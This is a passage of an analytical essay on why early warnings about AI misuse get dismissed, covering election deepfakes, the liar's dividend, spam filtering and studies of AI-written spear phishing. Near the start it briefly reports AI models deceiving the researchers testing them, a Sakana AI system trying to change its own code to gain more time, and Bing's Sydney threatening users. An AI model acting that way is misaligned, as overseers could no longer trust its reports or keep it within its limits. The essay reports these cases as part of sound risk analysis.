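The first alarm about a slowly growing danger will usually come too early. Suppose 100 people are watching a danger grow from level 1 to level 100, and each will speak up at a different level. If alarm is warranted from level 50, 49 people will speak too soon, the first of them at level 1. This can happen even if everyone is reasonable, because people disagree about where the threshold is and the most nervous person speaks first.

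Yudkowsky and Soares say science fiction taught everyone to watch for a bright red line, such as a machine announcing that it has feelings. In reality, they argue, a dull, reddish-brown line comes first, and companies and governments get used to ignoring it and keep doing so as it slowly turns red. Their other examples include Microsoft's Bing chatbot writing about engineering deadly viruses, models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceiving the researchers testing them, and a system from Sakana AI that tried to change its own code to get more time for a task. They agree that these systems were weak and not dangerous. They also think a warning shot, a limited incident that alerts people to a much larger danger, could still happen, but they consider it more likely that none will come, that it will come too late, or that the world will respond in a confused way.

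Most of these examples are about what AI systems do rather than how people misuse them, but the argument applies to misuse too. If someone warns in 2019 that machine-written propaganda will flood the internet and it doesn't happen that year, people stop taking the warning seriously.

The weak point is the claim that people keep dismissing a concern after a premature alarm. Early alarms are premature almost by necessity, but whether people stop listening afterward is an empirical question, and *The Lemoine Effect* offers illustrations rather than measurements. Its main illustration is also ambiguous. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the instructions that AI companies gave their models in 2025 as evidence that the companies were suppressing claims of consciousness instead of investigating their cause. But Anthropic's instructions told Claude to treat its own consciousness as an open question, and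 OpenAI's told ChatGPT to acknowledge, if pressed, that the matter was under debate. In April 2025 Anthropic also announced a research program on the possible welfare of its models. Leading companies were therefore discussing AI consciousness more openly than Google had when people laughed at Lemoine three years earlier.

If the easily alarmed speak first, listeners can guard against complacency by considering who is speaking now. The first warning from someone who dismissed all the earlier ones is much stronger evidence than another warning from the most nervous person in the company. Stenberg had complained for two years about invented bug reports before he wrote that the new ones were good, which made him a more convincing witness than someone who had predicted the improvement all along.

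### A warning shot is a conclusion

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern thinks that people who are waiting for a warning shot may not recognize one, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". They see an odd event that did no serious harm, and then have to decide whether it is a warning.

A warning shot by definition causes no great harm, so the attempt will look incompetent, perhaps even adorable. Gwern compares it to a small child who threatens to kill you. Adults laugh because the child can't do it and will almost certainly grow up to be a normal person. The AI system can't do it yet either, but there is no long record of such systems turning out well.

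Gwern's main example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened some users in early 2023. The threats were funny because Sydney couldn't carry them out. Microsoft patched the behavior, people set Sydney's lines to music, and later models that produced similar text drew little reaction. Someone who says "I will worry when there is a real warning shot" has therefore promised very little, because that person also decides what counts as real, a definition Gwern calls viciously circular.

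The same thing happens in engineering, where people call it normalization of deviance. A fault appears, nothing bad follows, and busy people come to treat it as routine. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals of shuttle booster rockets after several flights that landed safely. Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses of this kind, which organizations often fail to learn from.

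That last point is true but easy to overrate. After a tank explodes, investigators search the records for earlier trouble and nearly always find some. Sandman asks whether that tank had more near misses than the tanks that did not explode. If nobody has counted, the earlier trouble may not have been a warning. To know how often people wrongly ignore a warning, one would also have to count the many odd events that people ignored without consequence, which no one writes reports about.

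Gwern's conclusion that there will be no warning shots is too strong. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, but very little radiation escaped and nobody died. Sandman recalls that the nuclear industry saw it as a false alarm that showed how safe the technology was. The public saw a serious accident. These opposite reactions support Gwern's view that whether an event is a warning shot depends on what people conclude from it. But they also show that an event with no deaths can frighten a whole country if it is vivid enough.

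People can also fix the circularity by saying in advance what would change their minds. If a company writes down in January that it will change its payment rules once a cloned voice fools two employees in a test, it can't easily explain away that result in June.

### What makes people change their minds

The best reply to both arguments is that people do revise their views when the evidence is strong and concerns them. De Wolf and colleagues found that people who had been flooded in their current home worried more about flooding, were more concerned about its consequences and thought it more likely. Expecting a flood seems to teach people less than living through one. Those who were certain that Hurricane Dorian would affect their area worried more about flooding, but they were no more concerned about its consequences and did not think it more likely.

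Storm evacuations provide similar evidence. A 1998 study that Dillon describes found that most people in South Carolina who had evacuated for a hurricane that missed them did not take the next warning less seriously because of it. OpenAI rethought its plans for GPT-3 when its own customers misused the model in ways it had not expected, and Stenberg changed his mind about bug reports when he received good ones himself.

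If this reply is right, people eventually stop dismissing the risk, and the claim that an issue can't easily be raised again is too pessimistic for most kinds of misuse. For example, someone who thinks cloned voices always sound robotic will change their mind after hearing a good one.

If only strong personal evidence moves people, however, many will change their minds after a loss, as the flooded residents did. In the earlier example of the 15-month defense, waiting for a loss meant 17 months of exposure instead of 9. Even what people learn from a flood may not last. In the Florida survey, people who had been flooded before were more likely than others to feel less worried once Dorian had passed. Evidence that concerns one person also doesn't necessarily persuade others. Stenberg read the good bug reports himself, while many of the doubters among curl's users had only heard about them.

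How much this matters depends on the size of the first serious loss. A bank can survive its first loss to a convincing voice clone and defend itself better against the next one. But the reply doesn't address Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about a danger that would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

### The attempts that nobody notices

People can also underestimate a threat by judging it from the incidents they know about, even if they interpret each incident correctly and heed every warning. Good fakes are harder to notice than bad ones, so they are underrepresented among known incidents.

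Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts in a year. Of these, 800 are crude, and people notice 60% of them. The other 200 are capable, and people notice 5%. The next year there are again 1,000 attempts, but the number of capable ones has doubled. (The figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.)

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Crude attempts | 800 | 600 |
| Crude attempts noticed (60%) | 480 | 360 |
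| Capable attempts | 200 | 400 |
| Capable attempts noticed (5%) | 10 | 20 |
| All attempts noticed | 490 | 380 |
| Capable attempts that nobody noticed | 190 | 380 |

In the first year, capable attempts make up 20% of all attempts but only 2% of those people notice, so anyone who goes by the known cases will think nearly all misuse is clumsy. In the second year, the number of noticed incidents falls by 22%, while the number of unnoticed capable attempts doubles. A newspaper could accurately report the fall in known incidents, and its readers would relax even though they had more reason to worry than the year before.

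This result depends on the gap between the two detection rates and assumes that capable attempts replace crude ones. At these rates, every 100 attempts that switch from crude to capable reduce the number noticed by 55. If criminals instead made 200 more capable attempts and kept making all 800 crude ones, the number noticed would rise slightly, from 490 to 500. Growth in the total number of attempts can also hide the shift to capable ones. If 40% of attempts are capable, the total could grow from 1,000 to nearly 1,290 before people noticed more incidents than in the first year. By then, there would be more than 500 capable attempts, up from 200.

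A careful observer could track the capable share of noticed incidents instead of the total. That share rises from 2% to about 5%, which correctly suggests a shift toward more capable misuse. But the number of capable cases rises only from 10 to 20, which could partly be chance, and the observer has to recognize those 20 as capable.

The example also assumes that an attempt nobody notices at the time stays unnoticed. This is wrong for many crimes. A company that pays a fake supplier will find out when the real one asks for its money. If victims discover enough of the capable attempts later, the effect disappears and then reverses:

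| Share of capable attempts eventually noticed | Known incidents, first year | Known incidents, second year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 490 | 380 |
| 50% | 580 | 560 |
| 60% | 600 | 600 |
| 80% | 640 | 680 |

Known incidents rise as attackers improve only if the rate for capable attempts is above 60%, the rate for crude ones. The record then correctly shows the threat growing, but with a delay. If capable attempts double every six months and victims take six months to discover them, the known cases reflect half the current number. The selection effect should therefore be weakest for theft, where someone eventually misses the money, and strongest for misuse with no obvious victim, such as propaganda that readers never learn was fake.

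Discovering a crime late helps only if the victim also learns how it worked. Someone who loses their savings to a fake investment adviser may never learn that the adviser's face was computer-generated, and the theft is then recorded as ordinary fraud. The FBI is cautious about its count of AI-related losses for this reason. Total fraud losses are a useful check because they include such cases whether or not anyone spotted the AI, but they also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

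Specialists may have the opposite problem. Van Steen and colleagues note that cybersecurity datasets overwhelmingly cover successful attacks and the software used in them, and contain little about attacks that almost worked. Analysts who study these data see mostly attacks that succeeded, while office workers see mostly attacks crude enough to spot. The two groups may disagree about the threat simply because they see different samples, and office workers are the ones who have to decide whether to trust a caller.

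If complacency means preparing less than the available evidence warrants, it isn't quite fair to call this worker complacent, because the evidence in one person's inbox may suggest that the threat is mild. An employer has less of an excuse, because it can measure what its staff miss. Van Steen and colleagues suggest using simulated attacks to fill the gaps in the data. A bank could send its employees convincing fakes and count how many they report. If they report 5%, 10 reports of real attacks of similar quality would suggest about 200 attempts. The estimate would be rough with so few reports, and too low if the real attacks are more convincing than the simulated ones.

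## The case that the calm was justified: deepfakes in elections

Elections are the best evidence for the third position, that people were right to stay calm about the clumsy fakes. Experts have warned since at least 2019 that fake recordings would mislead voters on a large scale. The fakes have become far better since then, but researchers who looked for this effect have found little sign of it.

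### Pelosi, Zelensky and the Slovak recording

In May 2019, a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread on Facebook. Somebody had used ordinary editing software, not AI, to slow it to about three-quarters of its normal speed so that she seemed drunk. Facebook labeled the video as false and showed it to fewer people but refused to remove it, and it got millions of views. Pelosi remained Speaker until 2023.

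The fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in March 2022 did use AI, but badly. His head looked too large for his body, and his voice was too deep. In the video, which hackers put on a Ukrainian television channel's website, he told his troops to lay down their arms. Ukraine's government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release a fake surrender like this, and Zelensky quickly replied with a real video of himself. The fake was so poor that it would probably have failed even without the warning. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether such warnings work, or about how a good fake would have affected soldiers who weren't expecting one.

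The Slovak recording of September 2023 is harder to dismiss. Two days before a parliamentary election, an audio clip circulated in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk about rigging the vote. ABC News' *AI is helping shape the 2024 presidential race* counts it among the "more sinister" deepfakes. The clip appeared during a legally required pause in campaigning, which made it harder to rebut. Šimečka's party came second with 18% of the vote, behind Robert Fico's Smer, with 23%.

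Some commentators called Slovakia's election the first to be swung by a deepfake. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik disputed this in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* in 2024, arguing that there was little evidence for it and that Slovakia already had a serious problem with disinformation from its own politicians. The exit polls also count against the claim. Pollsters questioned people who had just voted, after the recording could have influenced them, and still found Progressive Slovakia ahead. The exit polls evidently understated Fico's support for some other reason, so a gap between the earlier polls and the result doesn't show that the recording worked. It may still have shifted the vote by a percentage point or two, but nobody can find out now.

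### The forecasts for 2024

Dozens of countries held national elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk, and warned that AI was making it worse.

Kapoor and Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists who favor resilience over restricting access to AI, had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. They checked that prediction at the end of the year in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide and judged whether the maker of each one meant to deceive. For those that were deceptive in intent, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

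They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI-generated presenters to avoid government retaliation, and a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages for an AI clone of his voice to read aloud. Of 22 cases in which candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed intended to improve the material rather than to mislead. The other 39 of the 78 cases were deceptive, but four of those were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts to deceive people about politics.

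All 39 deceptive cases could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars each. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, which found that cheap fakes (misleading media made without AI, like the Pelosi video) were seven times as common as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. In Bangladesh they were more than 20 times as common.

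The cost estimates are good evidence that AI did not make these fakes possible. They are weaker evidence about what AI could do in bulk, because a voice actor must be paid for each new script. The difference in cost also matters less to a campaign, which can easily afford a few hundred dollars, than to an individual. PolitiFact reported that the audio for the robocalls in President Biden's voice cost $1 and took 20 minutes to make, so almost anyone who wanted to make such a fake could afford to.

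The database may also be incomplete, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. A similar German Marshall Fund list, which started a few months earlier, has 133 entries. Because of the selection effect, any missing cases are probably the more convincing ones.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 AI-generated fakes that went viral during the British general election and 11 during the French and European Parliament elections combined. It found almost no evidence that AI had affected the results, according to VICE. The Abundance Institute, a think tank optimistic about new technology, tracked media coverage of AI in the US election and found no widespread effect on voters' views or behavior. Fact-checkers had responded to every incident it tracked that involved generative AI, but this tracker, too, would have missed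 fakes that nobody noticed.

### Why better fakes may not persuade more people

Kapoor and Narayanan explain these results by arguing that people seek out and share false stories that fit what they already believe. They don't need convincing, so a crude edit or a video game clip is enough. People on the other side will reject the story however realistic it looks. AI makes misinformation easier to produce but no easier to distribute, and the extra material competes for the attention of the same partisans.

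Two of the most widespread false stories of the 2024 US campaign were a claim that immigrants were eating people's pets and a story about the federal response to two hurricanes. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive either of them.

If this explanation is right, the calm was justified in 2019 and will still be justified when fakes are perfect. Kapoor and Narayanan say it may apply best to polarized countries with close races, where the main parties are about equally able to reach voters. It also applies less well to an audience with no strong prior view. A voter who has never heard of a candidate for county judge has little reason to reject a fake recording of that candidate.

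*Generative Propaganda* (2025), an interview study in India and Taiwan, disputes the explanation. Influencers and political consultants who used AI tended to make its use obvious, or to use it to promote someone rather than smear an opponent, largely to reduce their legal and reputational risks. On this account, deceptive deepfakes were rare because the people who could have made them feared the consequences. That fear could fade if a few campaigns try deceptive deepfakes and nothing happens to them.

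AI-generated videos can also persuade people without deceiving them. NPR (2024) reported that the Indonesian party Golkar posted a video in which an AI-generated Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. The video may have won votes even though viewers would have known that Suharto was dead, and a count of deceptive fakes would leave it out.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point to a record of false alarms. People feared a wave of AI-generated propaganda after GPT-2 in 2019, after Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023, and when AI photo editing became available on ordinary phones. In 1912, a member of Congress proposed to criminalize editing a person's photograph without consent. If the obstacle has been the same all along, this record is a good reason to doubt the next such warning. But Yudkowsky and Soares would expect similar premature alarms before a real danger, so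 the record alone doesn't show who is right.

### The liar's dividend

A fake can also do harm without fooling anyone, by making it easier to deny something real. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. A politician caught on tape can say the tape is a deepfake, and the excuse becomes more plausible as voters hear more about deepfakes.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician. The researchers then randomly assigned them to read a response from that politician or no response. Some responses stressed that it is hard to know what is true these days. Others called the story an attack by the politician's opponents, a claim that might rally supporters.

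Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician. They worked better than staying silent or apologizing, and EGAP's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* notes that they worked even on voters from the other party. But they helped mainly when participants had read about the scandal, and were largely ineffective when participants had seen it on video. The denials also did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

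The exception for video is reassuring only as long as people think video is hard to fake. Schiff and colleagues published their results before convincing AI video was widely available, and people who have since seen many AI-generated clips may no longer treat a recording as proof. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely said that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at a Detroit airport was AI-generated. Reporters who had been there could easily refute this, but his accusation would be easier to believe today. In the 2026 campaign, the Democrat Jasmine Crockett ran an ad that used AI to make her crowd look bigger, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns*.

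The liar's dividend weakens the case for calm, because crude fakes can contribute to it as well as good ones, and counts of deepfakes don't measure it. Kapoor and Narayanan list it among the real dangers of AI but leave it out of their analysis. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that he worries more about people dismissing real material than about them believing fakes (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026). But nobody has measured how often politicians escape a real scandal by dismissing real evidence as fake, and the experiments only surveyed people shortly after they read the denial.

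### The 2026 midterms

In 2024, hardly anyone paid to promote political ads made with AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of such spending in that year's US campaigns. It counted far more in 2026:

| Period ending | Ads found | Spending | Share of ads with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | 52% |
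| Early September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
| October 11, 2026 | 220 | more than $137 million | more than 70% |

The May figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, the September figures from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the October figures from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave a final total more than 3,000 times that of 2024. Republican-affiliated groups made about 90% of the ads.

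Much of this money did not pay for deepfakes. The count includes any ad made even partly with AI, such as one with a computer-generated handshake in place of stock footage. But the researchers miss ads whose use of AI is hard to see. They also find labeled ads more easily because they search partly by looking for AI disclaimers, so the true share without a label is probably higher than the table shows.

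Some of the ads did invent speech. James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was a frequent target. An ad by his opponent, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a made-up monologue on God and gender, Rogelberg reported. Another ad made it look as though Talarico supported "changing the gender of all your offspring", according to PolitiFact. Other ads were openly absurd, such as one in Alabama in which a candidate for lieutenant governor used an AI-generated raccoon that claimed to be his opponent's pet.

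Talarico won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that, after heavy losses in the midterms, Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. The results show that AI-made ads don't guarantee victory, but nobody believed they did. The results can't show whether the ads reduced Talarico's vote by a few thousand. He might have won by more without them, and Republicans lost many races that year for reasons unrelated to AI.

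Research on ordinary political ads gives a better idea of what to expect. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published 59 experiments on ads from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an ad changed people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and their vote choice by an estimated 0.7 percentage points. There is no obvious reason why an attack ad should work ten times better because it was made with AI. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, likewise said on Michigan Public in 2026 that political ads usually don't change voters' minds about candidates.

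### Rules and platforms after 2024

State legislators kept passing laws against election deepfakes after the quiet election of 2024, which suggests that the calm did not make them complacent. Texas and California passed the first such laws in 2019, and about 20 states had them by the end of 2024. By May 2026 the number was 28, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen reported in The Express Tribune (2026). Most of these laws require disclosure rather than banning deepfakes.

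Enforcement can be slow, so few of these laws qualify as defenses yet. Oregon passed its disclosure law in 2024. Two years later, the state was investigating Jonathan Lockwood, who had posted a series of AI-generated videos before losing a Republican congressional primary. OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, described him as a test case. Courts have also limited what states can do. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law that would have required large platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes.

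Labels also hurt the campaigns that use them. In an experiment that Brennen described to Marketplace (2024), AI labels lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who had used AI, though only slightly, partly because many viewers never noticed the label. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study by a foundation of political consultants, which also found that viewers trusted videos less when they had an AI disclaimer. Campaigns therefore have a reason to leave out the label if they expect no penalty for doing so, and most of the 2026 ads had no label.

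Congress did less. In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules for AI in campaign ads, saying that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation already covered them. In May 2026, AI-made ads were already common, but there was still essentially no federal regulation. In July, about three months before the midterms, senators introduced the *AI Ads Act* (2026), which would write the commission's interpretation into law.

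Most large social networks now require political advertisers to disclose AI-generated content. But in January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States, even though fact-checkers had helped expose the fakes of 2024. Meta gave free expression as its reason. The calm about deepfakes may have made the decision easier, but there is no good evidence that it was the cause.

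Campaigns seem to have changed most. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that campaigns had been slow to adopt AI video because they worried about ethics and their own voters' reactions. That caution was one reason the calm was justified, but the calm could weaken it, because the 2024 election gave campaigns little reason to keep worrying.

### Weak tools, working defenses or weak measurement

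The small effects found so far could have causes other than the one Kapoor and Narayanan propose, and those other causes would lead to different conclusions about the next election.

Deepfakes may have had little effect because the tools were too weak. VICE called AI-generated propaganda "still too shitty to make much of a difference". If so, the effects should grow as the fakes improve. The 2026 midterms are some evidence against this, because campaigns had much better tools, spent thousands of times as much, and still produced no obvious effect. But images like the crayon in a Bible are caricature, and these ads mostly tested whether mockery made with AI works better than other mockery. They didn't test a realistic recording from an unknown source that appears two days before a close vote, and the Slovak case is still the nearest thing to such a test.

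The defenses may have worked. Experts who spoke to PolitiFact after the 2024 election credited state laws, public attention and the platforms' rules, and the consultants in *Generative Propaganda* were worried about legal trouble. If alarm about deepfakes produced these defenses, the people who raised it deserve some credit for the calm, and relaxing now would be a mistake. Researchers could test the laws' effect by comparing ads by the same national group in states with and without them, before and after each law took effect. If the group fabricates as much speech where it risks a fine as where it doesn't, the laws have little effect.

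The measurements may also have been too poor to detect an effect. Brookings described what is known about AI in the 2024 election as "glimpses", drawn from news reports and examples that people submitted to an archive. Even a good poll would have trouble detecting an effect, because a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, while an ordinary ad moves vote choice by perhaps 0.7 points. An experiment that simply compared two groups of voters would need about 80,000 people in each to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. No study of election deepfakes has come close to that size, so the lack of evidence doesn't rule out an effect large enough to decide a close race.

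A smaller experiment could still test whether deepfakes have had little effect because the tools were poor or because demand for misinformation was low. Researchers could show people the same false claim as plain text, as a crude fake and as a convincing one, without telling them which is which, and then correct it before they leave. If poor tools have limited the effect, the convincing fake should change more minds, especially among people who don't already dislike the candidate. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, quality should make little difference. Repeating Schiff and colleagues' video experiment would also be useful, because if politicians can now discredit real videos by calling them fake, deepfakes are causing harm that a count of fooled voters would miss.

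Even clear evidence that the calm about deepfakes was justified would apply to fake recordings, not to everything AI can do in an election. In December 2025, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a conversation with a chatbot arguing for Harris had moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. They estimated this was roughly four times the effect of typical campaign ads in earlier elections. The chatbot didn't impersonate anyone, so a rule against deepfakes would not have applied to it.

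## Spam and phishing: software filters compared with staff training

It was hard to tell whether defenses had held back election deepfakes. Their effect on spam and phishing is easier to measure, because researchers can count the messages that reach inboxes and the links that readers click. Email also has the longest record of crude misuse followed by better versions, and defenders have had since the 1990s to try software, laws and staff training.

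### How a spam filter follows the spammer

Programmers at first wrote filter rules by hand. In *A Plan for Spam*, Paul Graham (2002) described spending about six months on this. A rule that only looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail, which he thought was far worse than letting some spam through.

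Graham then tried a statistical method called Bayesian filtering. He told an interviewer, Haskins, that he hadn't invented the method, only a variant that worked well and was easy to build. He collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and had a program count how often each word occurred in each set. If a word occurs 360 times in the spam and 20 times in the legitimate mail, the program doubles the legitimate count to reduce the risk of blocking real mail. It then divides each count by the number of messages in that set, which gives 9% and 1%. The word's spam probability is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. A word that occurs 400 times in the spam and 50 times in the legitimate mail has a spam probability of 10 / (10 + 2.5), or 0.8.

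If a new message contains both words, the program combines the two probabilities:

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.74 ≈ 0.97

The 0.72 covers the case where the message is spam, and the 0.02 the case where it is legitimate but contains both words anyway. Two fairly suspicious words together make a message very suspicious. The formula assumes that words occur independently and that spam and real mail are equally common. Neither is quite true, but the method still works well. Graham's program used the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from a neutral 0.5, including innocent ones like "tonight" that lower the result, and treated anything above 0.9 as spam. It missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no real mail, though he had tested it only on his own inbox.

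Suppose the spammer misspells the second word to get past the filter. Graham's program gives any word it has never seen a spam probability of 0.4.

| Stage | First word | Second word | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal spelling | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.97 | Blocked |
| New misspelling | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.86 | Delivered |
| After retraining | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | Blocked |

Misspelling a word to get past the filter works for a few messages. The recipient deletes each one with a "delete as spam" button, which adds it to the spam pile. Once the misspelling has appeared about five times in spam and never in real mail, its spam probability rises to 0.99. It is then stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling was, because honest senders don't write the word that way. The filter adapts without anyone having to identify the tactic or write a new rule.

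Spammers have not given up, although Graham hoped they would once filters were good enough. The security company Kaspersky classed about 47% of the world's email as spam in 2024, but most people see very little of it.

### What the law and sender authentication achieved

The US CAN-SPAM Act took effect in January 2004. It bans false sender information and misleading subject lines, and requires commercial emails to include a postal address and a way to unsubscribe. It doesn't ban unsolicited advertising. Companies have sued spammers under the law, and Facebook won a judgment of $873 million against one in 2008. But when the criminologist Alex Kigerl analyzed a large archive of spam in 2009, he found that the act had no observable effect on how much spam people sent.

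Graham had suggested a more modest use for such laws before Congress passed this one. He doubted that they would reduce the amount of spam sent, but noticed that filters could easily recognize the disclaimers some state laws required, so spammers who obeyed those laws would make their messages easier to block.

Congress also asked the Federal Trade Commission about a national "do not email" list. The commission advised against it in June 2004 because spammers could use the list as a directory of working addresses and nobody could reliably tell who had sent a message. Email had no built-in way to check that a message from a bank's address came from the bank.

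Engineers developed three standards to counter forged sender addresses. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a bank publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the recipient's email provider checks the list. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the bank's server adds a cryptographic signature, which the provider checks against a published key. A message can pass either check and still show the reader a false address. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the address the reader sees to match one that passed a check, and lets the bank ask providers to reject messages that fail.

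These standards worked as intended. Britain's tax authority credited DMARC with stopping about 300 million fake emails in its name in 2016. Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail addresses in 2022, and a year later reported that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching users had fallen by 75%. Better writing doesn't help an attacker pass these checks, because they don't depend on the text.

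Email authentication shows only which domain sent a message, and a criminal can register a domain that resembles a bank's and authenticate it properly. Authentication standards blocked exact impersonation of a domain, so attackers moved to lookalike addresses, where the reader or the filter again has to judge the message.

### Why some scams are badly written

Many people know the email from a supposed Nigerian prince who needs help moving a fortune. The story is so notorious that a scammer could easily choose a more believable one. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley argued that the story's absurdity helps the scammer.

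Sending the email costs almost nothing, but answering replies takes days or weeks of work. Most people who reply to a plausible email will become suspicious before they pay, and an absurd email puts them off at the start. The figures below are invented and assume that each victim pays $1,000.

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 10,000 | 300 |
| Victims who pay | 100 | 60 |
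| Profit if each reply costs $20 to handle | −$100,000 | $54,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $1 to handle | $90,000 | $59,700 |

At $20 a reply, the scammer does much better with the absurd email, despite losing 40 victims. Herley's argument is economic and doesn't show that scammers reason this way. Some may write badly, and others may copy a text that has worked before. Whatever the reason, a reader can infer very little about a sender's abilities from a clumsy email.

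With these figures, the plausible email becomes the better choice once handling a reply costs less than about $4. This matters more now, as the last row shows, because a chatbot that can keep up the correspondence brings the cost far below that. If Herley is right, some senders of ridiculous emails could switch to plausible ones as soon as doing so is more profitable, without learning anything new.

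### What language models changed

The best-known experiment on AI-written phishing is already a historical one. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors the email to its recipient. They built a tool that searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile and composed an email. They then sent emails to 101 volunteers in four groups:

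| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

Similar studies a year earlier had found that AI needed human help to match the experts. The later study had only about 25 people in each group, and they had signed up expecting targeted marketing emails, so they were probably more likely to click than office workers. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person.

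The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), repeats these percentages. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 56 studies, also includes them, but as an industry report's figures for real phishing operations. The figures match so exactly that the industry report was probably quoting the results from these 101 volunteers.

A much larger experiment found lower click rates. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 people at a university as part of its security training. Generic phishing emails got 3.9% of recipients to click, whether a person or an AI had written them. Emails personalized by AI got 10.0% to click, and emails personalized by hand got 24.2%. The AI emails cost about $0.03 each.

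Good prose alone made no difference in this experiment, but personal detail nearly tripled the click rate. The AI did much worse than people, but it started with only an email address, looked at no more than five web pages per person, and ran on freely available models. Czybik and colleagues regard their result as a lower limit on what attackers could do. For a criminal, the price matters more than the gap in quality. At these rates, someone who can write 20 careful emails a day by hand will get about 5 clicks, but could send 10,000 AI-written emails for $300 and get about 1,000.

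Good evidence on how filters have coped is scarcer. Chen and colleagues report that AI-written phishing has fewer spelling and grammar mistakes and reads more like ordinary business mail, which removes clues that both filters and readers relied on. They tested ten detectors on it, including the widely used free filters SpamAssassin and Rspamd, and concluded that developers need to test against many language models and rewriting methods. However, they ran each detector as released, without retraining it on the new messages. This is a fair test of a filter that nobody updates, but it leaves out the retraining that made Graham's method work.

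AI can also do the filtering. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to detect suspicious emails, and it caught 97.25% of 363 phishing messages without flagging any of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate emails are far too few to show that a filter is safe to use, because a filter that wrongly blocked a tenth of all real mail would still have about a 15% chance of passing that test. Google, which has much more data, reported in late 2024 that a language model trained on spam and phishing helped Gmail block 20% more spam than before, though outsiders can't check that figure.

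### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Most large employers also train their staff, typically by sending them a harmless phishing email and showing anyone who clicks the link a page that explains the mistake. This is close to a deliberate version of a crude incident, and it pairs a mild attack with a lesson, as inoculation researchers recommend.

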